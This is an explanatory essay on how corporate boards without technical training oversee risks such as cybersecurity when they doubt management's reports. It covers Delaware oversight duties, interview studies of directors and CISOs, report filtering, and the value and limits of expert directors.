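# How non-expert boards oversee technical risk when they distrust what management tells them

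## What a board can and cannot check for itself

A board of directors is legally responsible for supervising a company's management. It appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and answers to shareholders, and sometimes to a court, when something goes badly wrong. Some of these failures are technical, such as intruders in the company's computers, bacteria in a factory, or a design fault in an aircraft. Most directors have never worked in the relevant technical fields, so they learn about these dangers from reports written by the managers they supervise.

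This works well enough while directors trust management. Once they stop, those without technical training have few ways to find out for themselves whether their doubts are justified.

### Directors, managers and committees

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Nearly every big company takes the second option. Its officers run the business full time, and the board chooses the senior officers, approves strategy and budgets, and monitors the results.

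Some directors are also managers, usually including the chief executive. The others are outside directors (in Britain, non-executive directors), who hold no management job in the company and often serve on several boards. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, drew on interviews with 20 directors, 18 of them independent of management. The 20 averaged 2.75 directorships each over five years. Boards have outside directors because managers cannot credibly supervise themselves, but being outside the company also means these directors know less about it than its managers do.

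A board may delegate part of its work to a committee, which can have as few as one director under section 141(c) of the Delaware statute. Within the limits the board sets, the committee can use nearly all of the board's powers, though it cannot, for instance, change the bylaws. The audit committee oversees the accounts, and many boards also assign it cybersecurity, while others set up a safety committee. Only directors can sit on a statutory committee, so a panel of outside scientists may advise the board but cannot exercise its authority.

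The usual line between overseeing and managing comes from the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, who in 1983 separated the management of decisions from their control. Managers propose decisions and carry them out, and the board approves and monitors them. Directors call this "noses in, fingers out". *Why Boards Need Collective Cybersecurity Literacy*, an article from the American directors' association NACD by two executives of the security vendor Rubrik, applies the principle to a cyberattack, with managers running the response while the board governs disclosure, liability and reputation. On this view a board may ask how long the company would need to restart after an attack and who has tested that estimate, but choosing the backup software is management's job. The boundary is more a convention than a rule of law, since section 141(a) would allow a board to manage the company itself,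 and a board that doubts its managers will be tempted to cross it.

### One report, five readers

In an invented case, an engineer at a drug wholesaler discovers that the company's backup servers accept the same administrator passwords as its main network. An intruder who got into one could wipe both, leaving the company with nothing to restore from. The engineer has checked three of 40 sites, and half of her two-page report covers what she has not yet examined.

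Her manager has 60 other findings to deal with. He enters hers in a register with her rating ("high") and a date for the repair, but he leaves out her reasoning and the 37 sites that nobody has examined.

Next the register goes to the chief information security officer, or CISO, the executive who runs the company's cybersecurity and reports on it to the board. Corporate Board Member's *What Boards Get Wrong About Cybersecurity* describes a CISO trying "to compress a complex operational picture into slides". On the slides, the password problem is counted within an accurate summary figure, 94 per cent of high-rated findings on schedule, and no director could detect it from that. The NACD article lists other figures that boards often see, including millions of attacks blocked, 99.99 per cent uptime, and full compliance with recognised standards. A company can report all of these accurately and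 still be unable to recover from a serious attack.

The CISO's report on risk is also a report on her own work and that of her superiors, who in many companies stand one or more layers above her. She may therefore deliberately filter it, by leaving out, softening or selecting facts to make herself or her superiors look better. In interviews for *Inexpert Supervision*, expert directors, consultants and even CISOs said that self-serving reports obstruct oversight.

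The committee then hears the slides but may not understand what they mean. One director, quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, thought that CISOs and typical directors "speak two different languages", so a board can learn nothing from a presentation even when nobody has hidden anything. Finally, the committee's chair tells the full board in two sentences that the programme is broadly on track. Directors outside the committee cannot ask the engineer's question because they do not know there was one.

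Almost everyone along this route had a good reason to shorten the text. Sending the board the originals would not help much, because one department alone produces 60 two-page findings a quarter, which is more than a part-time director can read and understand.

Limited meeting time restricts what a board can check for itself. IANS Research's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) draws on answers from 663 CISOs in North America, 95 per cent of whom update their boards regularly, for roughly 30 minutes at a time. At 35 per cent of boards, only a committee hears those updates. The breakdown in IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders, but are they being heard?* shows that many CISOs get less time. Of those who meet their boards quarterly, 51 per cent get between 15 and 30 minutes and one in four gets less than 15. A CISO with 20 minutes a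 quarter has 80 minutes a year, including questions, to cover all the company's cyber risks.

Some boards give security more time. Dave MacKinnon, chief security officer of the software company N-able, told IT Brew that his time had grown from half an hour four years ago to 90 minutes every quarter, with a committee devoted to the subject. Nick Kakolowski of IANS doubts that lack of time is the main problem and would look first at how CISOs and boards use the time they have. Directors' responses in the IANS study give him some support, although only 17 directors took part, far too few for the study's percentages to mean much. About 14 were satisfied with what they heard about regulatory trends, and about eight with what they heard about the impact of evolving threats.

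Cybersecurity probably also gets more attention from boards than other technical risks do. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has required public companies to describe how their boards oversee it. A hazard with no such rule and no dedicated executive is less likely to get time on the board's agenda.

### Why accounts are easier to oversee

Management knows more about the risk than the board does, which economists call information asymmetry. More reporting solves only part of this problem. A report can give a director a fact she lacks, such as the 37 unexamined sites, but a longer report will not help if she cannot tell what the fact implies. A former Nasdaq director, quoted at the start of *Inexpert Supervision*, believed that most boards facing cyber risk can only "assess the credibility of the executives." This is a reasonable approach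 when directors cannot judge the claims themselves, but it stops working once they begin to doubt the executives.

The asymmetry can also exist without bad intentions. A CISO may spare herself effort or buy the wrong protection, but she may also be mistaken. An honest executive who has misjudged a danger will show the board the same reassuring slide as a dishonest one who understands it.

Boards also know less than management about the company's finances, but a century of scandals has produced ways to check what management reports. Accounting has common standards, so two accountants working from the same ledgers should arrive at similar profits. Listed companies must by law have an outside firm audit their annual accounts, and since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 the audit committee, rather than management, has hired that firm. Directors on audit committees can read a balance sheet. *Inexpert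 Supervision* sampled 1,000 American companies and found that all of them disclosed a financial expert on their board, but very few disclosed a cybersecurity expert.

The NACD paper adds that accounts look back over a closed quarter, whereas a cyber defence faces opponents who keep changing their methods. Its writers work for a company that sells such defences, but the point doesn't depend on their word. It also applies, less strongly, to technical risks that involve no deliberate opponent, such as bacterial contamination. Financial errors are also easier to detect. An invented profit usually fails to match the bank balance eventually, but a year without a breach, an explosion or a contaminated batch can result from either good precautions or luck. Auditors still miss some frauds, but they give a director who distrusts the finance chief a qualified outsider to ask. A director who distrusts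 the CISO often has no equivalent unless the board has hired one.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Delaware judges distinguish between what directors should do and what a court will hold them liable for. In a 2013 ruling reproduced in H2O's open legal casebook *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, the Court of Chancery called the first the standard of conduct and the second the standard of review, and said the second is always more forgiving. A board that oversaw its company badly can therefore still win in court.

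The duty of oversight requires directors to set up a reporting system for important risks and to respond to what it shows. Lawyers name it after *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter*. Under the test, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if, having one, they "consciously failed to monitor or oversee" it. The shareholders in *Stone* lost even though the company had paid about $50 million in penalties. Its directors had installed a compliance officer, a compliance department and a committee on suspicious activity.

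Both branches of the test require bad faith. Directors seldom write down that they have decided not to look, so judges have to infer this state of mind from outward signs, as *Conceptualizing Caremark*, by the legal scholar Roy Shapira (2025), explains. If the complaint is that no system existed, judges consider how central the risk was to the business. If the complaint is that directors ignored warnings, judges consider how clear the warnings were and how directly they pointed to the harm that followed.

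For two decades such suits almost always failed, until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker that had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 in which three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, management had received ten reports of listeria in the preceding year, and the shareholder who sued alleged that none had reached the board. The minutes of board meetings did not mention them.

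The directors' defence, as Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* summarises it, was that Blue Bell complied with food regulations, had sanitation manuals, paid outsiders for testing and audits, and had managers who briefed the board on operations. The lower court accepted this and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed because the defence described only what management did. The board had no food-safety committee and no procedure that required anyone to raise the subject with it, so managers decided whether directors would hear about it. The court held that if this were enough for a risk "essential and mission critical" to the company, *Caremark* "would be a chimera", as quoted in a commentary on JD Supra.

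*Marchand* thus added the requirement that information about a risk critical to the business reach the board by a route that does not depend on management's discretion. Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion left boards great freedom in designing the reporting system; the minimum, as quoted in Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), is that they "try". The court ruled before any trial, based on the shareholder's allegations, and decided only that his claim could proceed.

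Later cases show the limits of this duty. In *City of Detroit Police Fire Ret. Sys. v. Hamrock* (2022), shareholders of the gas company NiSource sued over the Greater Lawrence explosions and argued that its board had no system for overseeing pipeline safety. The court found that their own allegations indicated it had one. Shapira nonetheless sees a change since the years when courts routinely dismissed such suits. He says judges now fault directors for what they failed to learn as well as for what they knew, and give shareholders easier access to internal documents. Boeing's directors faced a suit on the same theory after the 737 MAX crashes. Shapira also considers it unsettled whether the duty covers business risks or only breaches of law. Blue Bell was subject to food-safety regulations, but the duty may not cover a technical danger that no regulation addresses, however large it is.

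Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, however, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith upon" the company's records and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers relying on outside advisers if the director reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise and if the company chose them with reasonable care. Without some such rule, few sensible people would join a board, because no director can verify every figure she is given.

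Directors' protection when they rely on management's reports conflicts with their duty to oversee, and both depend on good faith. Shapira writes that directors who delegate a company's most critical risks and "uncritically accept whatever information is supplied to them" are probably not trying in good faith to oversee anything. A director who has seen a plain warning also cannot keep citing a reassuring report that the warning contradicts. Courts distinguish red flags from yellow ones and do not expect directors to respond to every warning. But telling the two kinds of flag apart may take technical judgment that a non-expert director lacks, and if she asks management, she is relying on its reports again.

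*Marchand* largely prevents a director from protecting herself by avoiding warnings she could later be accused of consciously ignoring, where the risk is critical to the business. Section 141(e) protects her when she relies on management's reports and believes them. Once she has serious reason to think that management is shading those reports, good faith becomes harder to claim, and a misgiving recorded in the minutes may later be used as evidence. The section does not specify what she should rely on instead.

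## How non-expert directors handle technical reports

A director may rely in good faith on a report she cannot judge. It is harder to find out how directors use such reports in practice, because boards meet in private and seldom admit researchers. For cybersecurity, the fullest evidence comes from two teams who interviewed directors and also the executives and consultants who brief them. Their interviews can be used to compare directors' views of their own oversight with those of the people they oversee.

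*Inexpert Supervision*, by Michelle Lowry, Anthony Vance and Marshall Vance of Virginia Tech, draws on the American interviews with 20 directors, 11 executives in charge of security, most of them CISOs, and seven senior consultants. Five of the directors counted as experts because they had been responsible for managing cybersecurity. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (2025), by Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, draws on 18 interviews in Britain with six executives, four outside directors, five CISOs and three consultants, all of whom worked with very large organisations. These interviews took place in the first half of 2021, but transcription, redaction and checks by the interviewees' employers delayed publication for years.

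Both teams recruited by snowballing, asking each interviewee to introduce them to others. This is probably the only way to reach such people, but it favours those who know one another and care about the subject. The British team found its first contacts through a research programme co-funded by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical agency, and acknowledges that the directors it interviewed may have thought about cybersecurity more than most. Neither team watched a board meeting or checked whether companies with better-informed boards suffered fewer breaches. The counts below therefore show what a few dozen people believed and can't be read as proportions of all boards.

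The American interviewees divided as follows on three questions. Not everyone addressed each one, so the totals vary.

| Question | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect the questions directors ask? | 3 yes, 8 no, 2 mixed | 5 yes | 12 yes, 1 mixed |
| Is filtering by CISOs a concern? | 4 yes, 7 no, 1 mixed | 4 yes, 1 mixed | 12 yes, 4 no |
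| Does effective oversight require expertise? | 5 yes, 8 no, 2 mixed or unclear | 4 yes, 1 mixed or unclear | 12 yes, 1 no, 3 mixed or unclear |

Self-interest alone could produce this pattern, since people have reason to praise expertise they have and play down expertise they lack. The Virginia Tech researchers accept that such bias is likely, but it explains the CISOs' answers less well. One CISO observed that an expert on the board demands more of the CISO. People do not usually ask for a stricter supervisor, but a CISO who struggles to get attention may see an expert director as an ally.

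### What directors ask

On the American boards, the CISO reported yearly, quarterly or, in some cases, every two months. Directors also took training courses and received reports from outside consultants. Half of the directors, especially non-experts, worried that one of their companies would suffer the next famous breach.

*Inexpert Supervision* reports the questions that experts remembered non-expert boards asking. Most of the experts described questions that were either very general ("How are we doing?") or prompted by the news ("Could that happen to us?"). CISOs got more questions after the press reported a breach at another company, but interest faded with the story. With many questions, directors wanted to be taught what the danger was rather than find out whether their company was handling it properly. Other questions came from lists that directors' associations publish. An expert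 director had noticed colleagues relying on these lists without fully understanding the questions.

Anyone can find a sensible first question. A consultant thought expertise showed in the follow-up questions, because each has to build on the CISO's last answer. At the hypothetical drug wholesaler whose backup servers share passwords with its main network, a non-expert director might read "Are our backups secure?" from a list and hear that 94 per cent of high-rated findings are on schedule. She has no reason to ask more, because the figure is accurate and she can't tell that it measures something other than backup security. Someone who had once rebuilt a network after an attack would ask whether an intruder with the main administrator password could delete the backups, and then at how many sites anyone had checked. Those two questions would lead her to the 37 unexamined sites.

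Of the 13 non-expert directors who discussed how experts' questions compared with their own, eight saw no substantial difference. One could not imagine what more he and his colleagues could have asked. Another, who sat on a board with an expert, had not noticed her asking better questions. But a self-described inexperienced director acknowledged that a colleague knew "where some of the stumps are underneath the water".

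Opdenbusch and colleagues attribute much of the silence to embarrassment. They say outside directors avoid technical questions for fear of exposing themselves as novices, which leaves the CISO in control of the conversation. The evidence is thinner than the paper's abstract suggests. Only four of the 18 interviewees made the point, two of them outside directors, and they were describing boards in general rather than their own behavior. A consultant in the American interviews made a similar point, saying that nobody on a board wants to ask what an acronym means, but an American director said he and his colleagues were "not afraid of not knowing". Interviews can hardly settle this, because a director too embarrassed to question a CISO is unlikely to admit it to an interviewer.

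Minutes avoid some of these difficulties because they are written at the time and for another purpose. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), analysed the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. Directors asked for further information or an update on 8 per cent of the issues they discussed and disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5 per cent. Management presented only one option on 99 per cent of issues. But in 63 per cent of meetings, directors asked for more information at least once, took the initiative, or declined to vote with the chief executive.

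The Israeli figures cover all kinds of business at companies with an unusual shareholder, and they don't separate technical subjects from familiar ones. The low rate of requests may also mean that the papers were good. As a baseline, though, the figures show that directors seldom ask for more information across all the subjects a board handles, many of which they understand well. A non-expert who asks a CISO to come back with better information is therefore departing from ordinary boardroom habit as well as admitting ignorance.

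### Coaching by the CISO

A director who doesn't know what to ask for can ask the CISO to tell her. Experts in the American interviews called this coaching, and *Inexpert Supervision* uses the word for three kinds of help: teaching directors the subject, telling them what a report should contain, and guiding their decisions. Nearly all the CISOs did some coaching. They ran introductory classes at board meetings and met directors privately to gauge how much each understood. One presented a widely used security framework to show what a good programme should look like. Another told the board how mature the company's security ought to become, a strategic choice that directors would normally expect to make themselves. A third steered the board towards a particular kind of audit because the directors "didn't know what they were asking for".

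In one case, a CISO gave the board a list of questions it should ask him or her. The online appendix to *Inexpert Supervision* quotes a CISO, probably the same one, who found an article on the ten questions boards should ask CISOs, wrote out the answers, and put them in the directors' document store before anyone had asked.

A question is useful to an overseer partly because the person answering has not chosen it. Here the CISO chose the questions from a published article and answered them in writing, so the directors only had to read. The Virginia Tech researchers call the general pattern circular governance, in which the supervised executive sets the terms of the supervision. The answers may still have been frank, and the exercise perhaps saved 20 minutes of a short meeting for something better.

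In the British interviews, one CISO similarly organised training for the outside directors because they "needed to be educated first before they could be challenging". Another was asked by the chair of the audit committee to write him a book on cyber. That CISO also met the chair before every board meeting to go into more detail and plan the session so that the right issues would come up. The CISO considered this part of helping directors do their job.

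A CISO can coach directors in good faith. Somebody has to teach them, and the CISO knows the company's systems better than any outside trainer. But the coaching is only as good as the CISO's judgment. If she mistakenly believes that keeping intruders out matters far more than recovering from an attack, she will teach the board to look at blocked attacks, report a large number of them, and be congratulated. The directors will have conscientiously applied a standard that contains her mistake. For this reason, Opdenbusch and colleagues advise boards not to rely only on CISOs for training.

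If directors hand control to CISOs, they do so because of what they don't know, so even a tough-minded board with no ties to management could do the same. Earlier research on weak boards usually blamed powerful chief executives or their friendships with directors. Neither explanation fits CISOs, who are seldom powerful and struggle for standing among their fellow executives.

Coaching also takes time that boards don't have. Among 80 large American companies, 78 per cent assigned cybersecurity to the audit committee in 2025, up from 62 per cent in 2019, according to data from the accounting firm EY published by NACD. These committees are made up largely of people who know accounting. An expert director in the American interviews guessed that audit committees spent 90 per cent of their time on the numbers and, at best, the rest trying to understand cybersecurity.

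Extra effort by a non-expert director may not help much either. One such director volunteered to meet the CISO and the chief information officer, who runs the company's computing, every two months for a close look at security, but found it overwhelming. The chief information officer described the sessions as three to four hours of training for the director, with no immediate benefit to the security programme. They may help later if the director stays on the board and the subject doesn't change too fast.

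### Turning the risk into a budget

Directors who can't discuss a technical danger can still discuss the budget for managing it. In interviews by Opdenbusch and colleagues, 11 of the 18 participants described setting the budget as the only decision boards make about cybersecurity. One CISO, after two or three years at a company, could not think of anything the board had dictated. Another said directors always asked whether they were providing enough money. A third had to ask the board for less money and more challenge.

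Directors can learn little from a budget about how well the company is protected. The drug wholesaler could double its spending on software that detects intruders and leave the backup passwords unchanged. Budgets appeal to directors because they can be compared with last year's or a competitor's, and because approving one feels like doing something. An American non-expert director said that companies would spend almost without limit to "check the box" while often not understanding how much risk the money removed.

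Concentrating on the budget also makes it harder for the board to hold the CISO accountable. A British outside director pointed out that security managers can get away with a lot when directors don't understand the subject, and can later blame a lack of budget. A board that has only provided funding finds this excuse hard to answer, and will be inclined to approve whatever the CISO requests next time.

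Some decisions about cybersecurity need little technical knowledge. Opdenbusch and colleagues suggest that boards decide how long an outage the company could tolerate after an attack, and in which countries and with which partners it should store its data. One executive they interviewed wanted directors to settle in advance whether the company would pay a ransom. These are questions of risk appetite, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. Seven interviewees used the term, but nobody explained how a board had set its appetite for cybersecurity risk.

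Boards have little time for such debates. One British outside director counted 16 hours a year for overseeing an entire company. The full board's passivity is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because all 18 interviewees said that risk or audit committees did most of the work. These committees question the CISO and the chief information officer at greater length, and boards usually follow their recommendations. But a committee may understand the answers no better than the full board does, depending on who sits on it.

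### When disengagement looks like diligence

Disengagement is a board's retreat from a technical subject into listening, approving budgets and noting reports. A disengaged board can still have an excellent attendance record. Its minutes for the year might record four presentations by the CISO, a dozen questions, a training session, a comparison with competitors and an increase in the security budget. A conscientious expert board could produce the same minutes, but its directors would also have tested what the CISO said, which minutes rarely show.

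This kind of oversight is symbolic. It follows accepted procedure without testing what management says, whether or not the directors realise it. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that directors did realise it and followed the procedure to satisfy outsiders. Writing on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the Virginia Tech researchers report that the non-expert directors they met believed in what they were doing. These directors copied practices recommended by regulators, other companies and directors' associations, and assumed that the practices would work as well for them as for an expert.

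Directors in larger samples are also confident. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 73 per cent of about 160 respondents agreed that their own understanding of cybersecurity was strong enough for effective oversight, and 75 per cent said the same of their board's collective understanding. Only 27 per cent thought the board would benefit from recruiting a director with cybersecurity expertise. In an older survey cited in *Inexpert Supervision*, 577 American directors ranked cybersecurity last among 19 areas for their board's effectiveness. This is compatible with the NACD results, because a director can think the board weaker on cybersecurity than on anything else and still think it good enough.

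The Virginia Tech researchers doubt some scholars' proposal that fear of lawsuits would move boards from ceremonial to substantive oversight. Directors who sincerely believe that their oversight works will respond to legal pressure by doing more of the same, such as asking for a longer report or for six presentations a year instead of four. *Marchand* may have this effect on cautious boards, since a board can install the required reporting system without adding anyone who understands the reports.

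The label "symbolic" calls for some caution, however, because it reflects experts' opinions of non-experts, and nobody has shown that the boards in question left their companies any less secure. Routine reporting may do some good even when directors understand little of it. A CISO who must report to the board every quarter has to put her programme in order, and she can speak directly to people above her immediate superiors, which few managers at her level can do. One British CISO said that regulation helped simply by raising the subject's profile with boards, since otherwise it might get pushed down. These benefits come from having to appear before a board at all, and they don't help directors find out whether the CISO is right.

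### Whether directors expect filtering

Roughly half of the non-expert directors in *Inexpert Supervision* were not concerned about CISOs filtering reports to serve themselves. None of the expert directors shared that view. One would expect non-experts to be especially wary, since they are the least able to detect such filtering. The exact share is unclear because the paper's table counts seven of 12 non-experts as unconcerned and four as concerned, but the printed percentages don't match these counts and would fit six of 13.

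The non-experts gave reasons for their view. One compared CISOs to internal auditors, who in that director's experience don't try to hide things and know there will always be more work to do. Another noted that the CISO appeared before the board alongside an external auditor and could use a bad finding to argue for a bigger budget. The budget argument is a good one, but it also means that a CISO who wants money has a motive to make the danger look worse. Directors who worry only about reassuring reports could fail to notice when someone has slanted an alarming one just as carefully.

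Some first-hand accounts count against this. A CISO recalled working under a chief information officer whose standing instruction was to "paint your performance in the best possible light". The board heard that everything was on track when things were going less smoothly. The next chief information officer refused to show directors figures that made security spending look inefficient. In both cases the pressure came from the CISO's superior. The comparison with an internal auditor leaves out this pressure, because an internal auditor usually has a protected route to the audit committee. A consultant had watched talented CISOs use their likability to put boards at ease while things were going badly.

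To find out how common this is, the Virginia Tech researchers surveyed another 33 CISOs and asked them to estimate what share of all CISOs filter board reports for self-serving reasons. The median estimate was 40 per cent, and only one respondent answered zero.

That figure is the median guess of 33 people about their peers, so it does not show that 40 per cent of CISOs filter or that 40 per cent of reports are false. The researchers asked about peers because people describe other people's misconduct more freely than their own, but the guesses may rest as much on gossip as on observation. Only 2 per cent of the invited members of a large professional network responded, and they may have been those with the strongest feelings on the subject. Respondents could also have counted anything from choosing a flattering chart to concealing a serious security weakness as filtering. The survey does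 show that a group of CISOs overwhelmingly believed that some of their peers filter. Many of the directors who receive such reports did not consider filtering a concern.

Even an expert director can find it hard to tell whether a CISO is confusing the board on purpose. One described some briefings that were too abstract for the board to grasp and others that were too technical for it to follow. In both cases the board asked a perfunctory question or two and moved on. The director didn't know whether CISOs did this deliberately. A non-expert director leaves equally uninformed either way, but what she should do next depends on the CISO's intent. A CISO who confuses the board by accident needs help with her slides, while one who does it deliberately may need replacing.

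Several interviewees were sure that expert directors can recognise a whitewash. This is reasonable, but neither team tested it, for instance by giving experts and non-experts the same doctored report. The four non-experts who worried about filtering were more alert to it than their colleagues but no better equipped to find it.

### How many boards have an expert

The obvious remedy is to appoint a director who understands the subject. Estimates of how many boards have done so range from about one in eight to more than three in four, mostly because definitions of expertise differ.

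*Inexpert Supervision*, a study by Virginia Tech researchers, sampled 1,000 companies in 2020 and found that 14.7 per cent disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related experience. A separate analysis in 2023 put the figure at 12 per cent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Both figures count only disclosures, and a company might have an expert without mentioning it.

Research that NACD published ahead of the SEC's new rules found that more than three-quarters of boards had at least one cyber expert. Only three in ten directors in the research rated their board's ability to oversee a cyber crisis highly, which suggests that the word "expert" was used loosely. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *State of Cyber Awareness in the Boardroom* (2023) helps to explain the gap. It placed 52 per cent of companies in a category where some director had an indirect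 connection to cyber security but had never worked in it. A director could qualify by sitting on the board of another technology company, completing a course or joining a cyber association.

Few directors have cybersecurity qualifications, even on the committees responsible for it. *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (Proudfoot and Madnick, 2026) cites a study of 239 directors who sat on such committees at 62 firms. One had a formal education in the subject, five had completed training or certification, and 16 had relevant practical experience. At most 22 of the directors, or about 9 per cent, therefore had any of these qualifications. Nearly three-quarters of the hundred largest American companies say they seek cybersecurity expertise for the board, according to EY's Pat Niemann.

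In 2022 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required companies to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise, according to wording the Digital Directors Network quoted in a 2025 petition to the SEC. The rule would not have required companies to appoint such a director. The Virginia Tech researchers reviewed 191 letters that the SEC received about its cybersecurity proposals and reported the results in the appendix to *Inexpert Supervision*. Of the 83 letters that discussed directors' expertise, 48 opposed the disclosure, 27 supported it and eight took some other position.

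Opponents of the SEC's proposal to make companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise feared that investors would treat it as a requirement to appoint an expert. They argued that there were too few qualified people, that small companies would lose them to larger ones, and that such directors might contribute little on other subjects. Supporters, including a group of senators and the head of CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, wanted investors to know who on the board could assess the risk. The SEC left the proposal out of its final rule in 2023, so companies don't have to say whether any director understands cybersecurity.

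### What an expert changes, and what she may not

The case for putting an expert on the board rests mostly on a few anecdotes. One expert director questioned a CISO and concluded that the CISO was old-fashioned for focusing on keeping intruders out when it was more sensible to assume that some would get in. The company replaced the CISO, and the director doubted that the board would have done so without an expert. In Britain, an outside director with some knowledge of the field noticed that executives had started sending more technical people to board meetings, and had heard that the director's own questions were the reason. These directors are reporting their own success, but the effects are plausible because managers prepare differently when someone in the room may catch them out.

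However, expertise goes out of date. A British outside director doubted that anyone could keep up without a full-time job in the field, and an American one said that an expert of five years ago might not be much of an expert today. Proudfoot and Madnick quote a director who is the technology specialist on several boards, lives in Silicon Valley, and still has trouble keeping up. How much this matters depends on what the board needs the expert for. Knowledge of current attack methods goes out of date quickly, but a sense of how security reports go wrong, and of which reassuring figure hides a site nobody examined, probably lasts longer. Boards can also recruit people who still work in the field, although those people have the least time to spare.

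Leaning too heavily on one person is a more serious danger. Oriane Couchoux (2024), in *Navigating Knowledge and Ignorance in the Boardroom*, studied how audit committee members oversee financial reporting. As *Inexpert Supervision* describes her findings, members choose roles based on how much they think they know. Those who feel more expert monitor closely, while those who feel less expert may play a more symbolic part and rely on their colleagues. This is tolerable for financial reporting because at least one member is an expert and an outside auditor also checks the accounts.

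The same division of labour is fragile when a board has only one security expert, because the other directors can't follow either her or the CISO. If she misses something, likes the CISO too much, or is out of date, nobody else is in a position to notice, and the board may be more confident than it was before she joined. Opdenbusch and colleagues observed that where a board had a knowledgeable outside director, power moved from the CISO to that director. They doubt that appointing experts would do much to correct the imbalance. A British outside director objected on principle, arguing that every member should know a little about cybersecurity because oversight is a collective activity. These are reasons to have two experts, or to train the other directors enough to question the one they have, rather than to have none.

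Expertise may also change what directors want. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014), examined American banks around the crisis of 2007–2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better in those years and markedly worse during the crisis. The paper's tests did not support the suspicion that dominant chief executives had picked experts who would not challenge them. The results fit the simpler explanation that directors who understood the risks supported taking them because the risks were profitable.

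The parallel between banks and cybersecurity is loose. A bank earns money by taking financial risk, but a company earns nothing from a weak password, so a former CISO has no comparable reason to favour risk. The parallel is closer where the hazardous technology is also the product, because an expert's career may have taught her to value the technology as well as understand it. The banks' example still shows that people who know more about a risk don't necessarily want less of it, so a board that recruits experts should not assume they will be cautious.

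Few studies directly test whether a technical background improves security decisions. Opdenbusch and colleagues mention one, in which other researchers analyzed 208 sessions of a tabletop game, 44 of which included board members, and found no significant difference in decision-making performance between players of different backgrounds. The game is a poor model of a board meeting, since no player has to get the truth out of a CISO with a reputation to protect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that expertise helps.

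Proudfoot and Madnick, who draw on interviews with more than 75 directors and the executives who deal with them, think boards should concentrate on choosing and judging a good security executive rather than on recruiting more experts. That task is closer to what former chief executives know how to do. Directors can watch how a CISO performs in a real or simulated incident, and an exercise may expose weaknesses that a slide would not. But the board still has to judge the credibility of the person in front of it, and between incidents the likable CISOs who put their boards at ease would do well on that test. Proudfoot and Madnick also want boards to bring in outside consultants, but experts in the American interviews warned that non-experts may struggle to decide what kind of review they need or to judge its quality.

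The most useful intervention in either set of interviews required little technical skill. An American expert director, the chief information officer of another organisation, suggested that the board commission an independent review of the company's security. The other directors asked what she was worried about. She said she didn't know, and had no way of knowing without a review. The CISO later called her push "one of the better things that happened to us" and said that without it the company would have had neither the review nor the system it now used to measure its progress. Any of her colleagues could have made the same request, but her experience had taught her that a lack of specific worries was no reason to be satisfied.

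## When boards doubt management and when they doubt its critics

The American director who asked for a security review without being able to name a worry was probably unusual. Doubt about management more often begins with something specific, such as an accident or a newspaper story. Directors then have to work out what they doubt. They may doubt managers' candour and suspect them of holding something back. They may think managers are frank but doubt their competence to understand the danger. Or they may doubt that anyone could measure the risk reliably.

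### Candour, competence and measurement

One slide can raise all of these doubts. At the hypothetical drug wholesaler, the CISO reports that 94 per cent of high-rated findings are on schedule, and a director feels uneasy about the figure without knowing why.

If the CISO knows that nobody has checked 37 of the 40 sites for shared backup passwords and has left this out, her answers to further questions will probably be just as polished. The director needs to hear from the engineer, or from someone else whose words the CISO doesn't edit. In the worst case, the board needs a different executive. The directors of the AI company OpenAI decided this in 2023 when they dismissed their chief executive, saying he lacked candour.

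Now suppose the CISO has read the engineer's finding but hasn't grasped that an attacker with one stolen password could destroy both the network and its backups. Asking her to be more open won't help, because she is already telling the board everything she believes. Somebody with the right training has to check her reasoning.

Finally, suppose the CISO has understood the problem and disclosed all of it, and the director asks how likely an attack on the backups is this year. Nobody, including a new CISO, can answer that with much confidence. The board can still settle questions that don't depend on the probability, such as how many days the wholesaler could survive without its systems and how much it would pay for a faster recovery.

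A board can mistake uncertainty about a risk for a reason to distrust the manager reporting it. A CISO who declines to estimate the chance of an attack may sound evasive or incompetent when she is right that nobody knows. If the board replaces her, her successor will learn to give firmer numbers than the evidence supports. A board can also make the opposite mistake and believe a manager who hides a problem by saying that the risk is too complex to measure.

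Non-expert directors probably tend to treat every doubt about what management tells them as a doubt about its honesty, because they can investigate honesty themselves. They can compare what a manager said in March with what he wrote in January without technical training, but they need that training to judge whether an engineer's argument is sound. A board that relies on judging its executives' credibility is therefore better able to catch a lie than an honest mistake.

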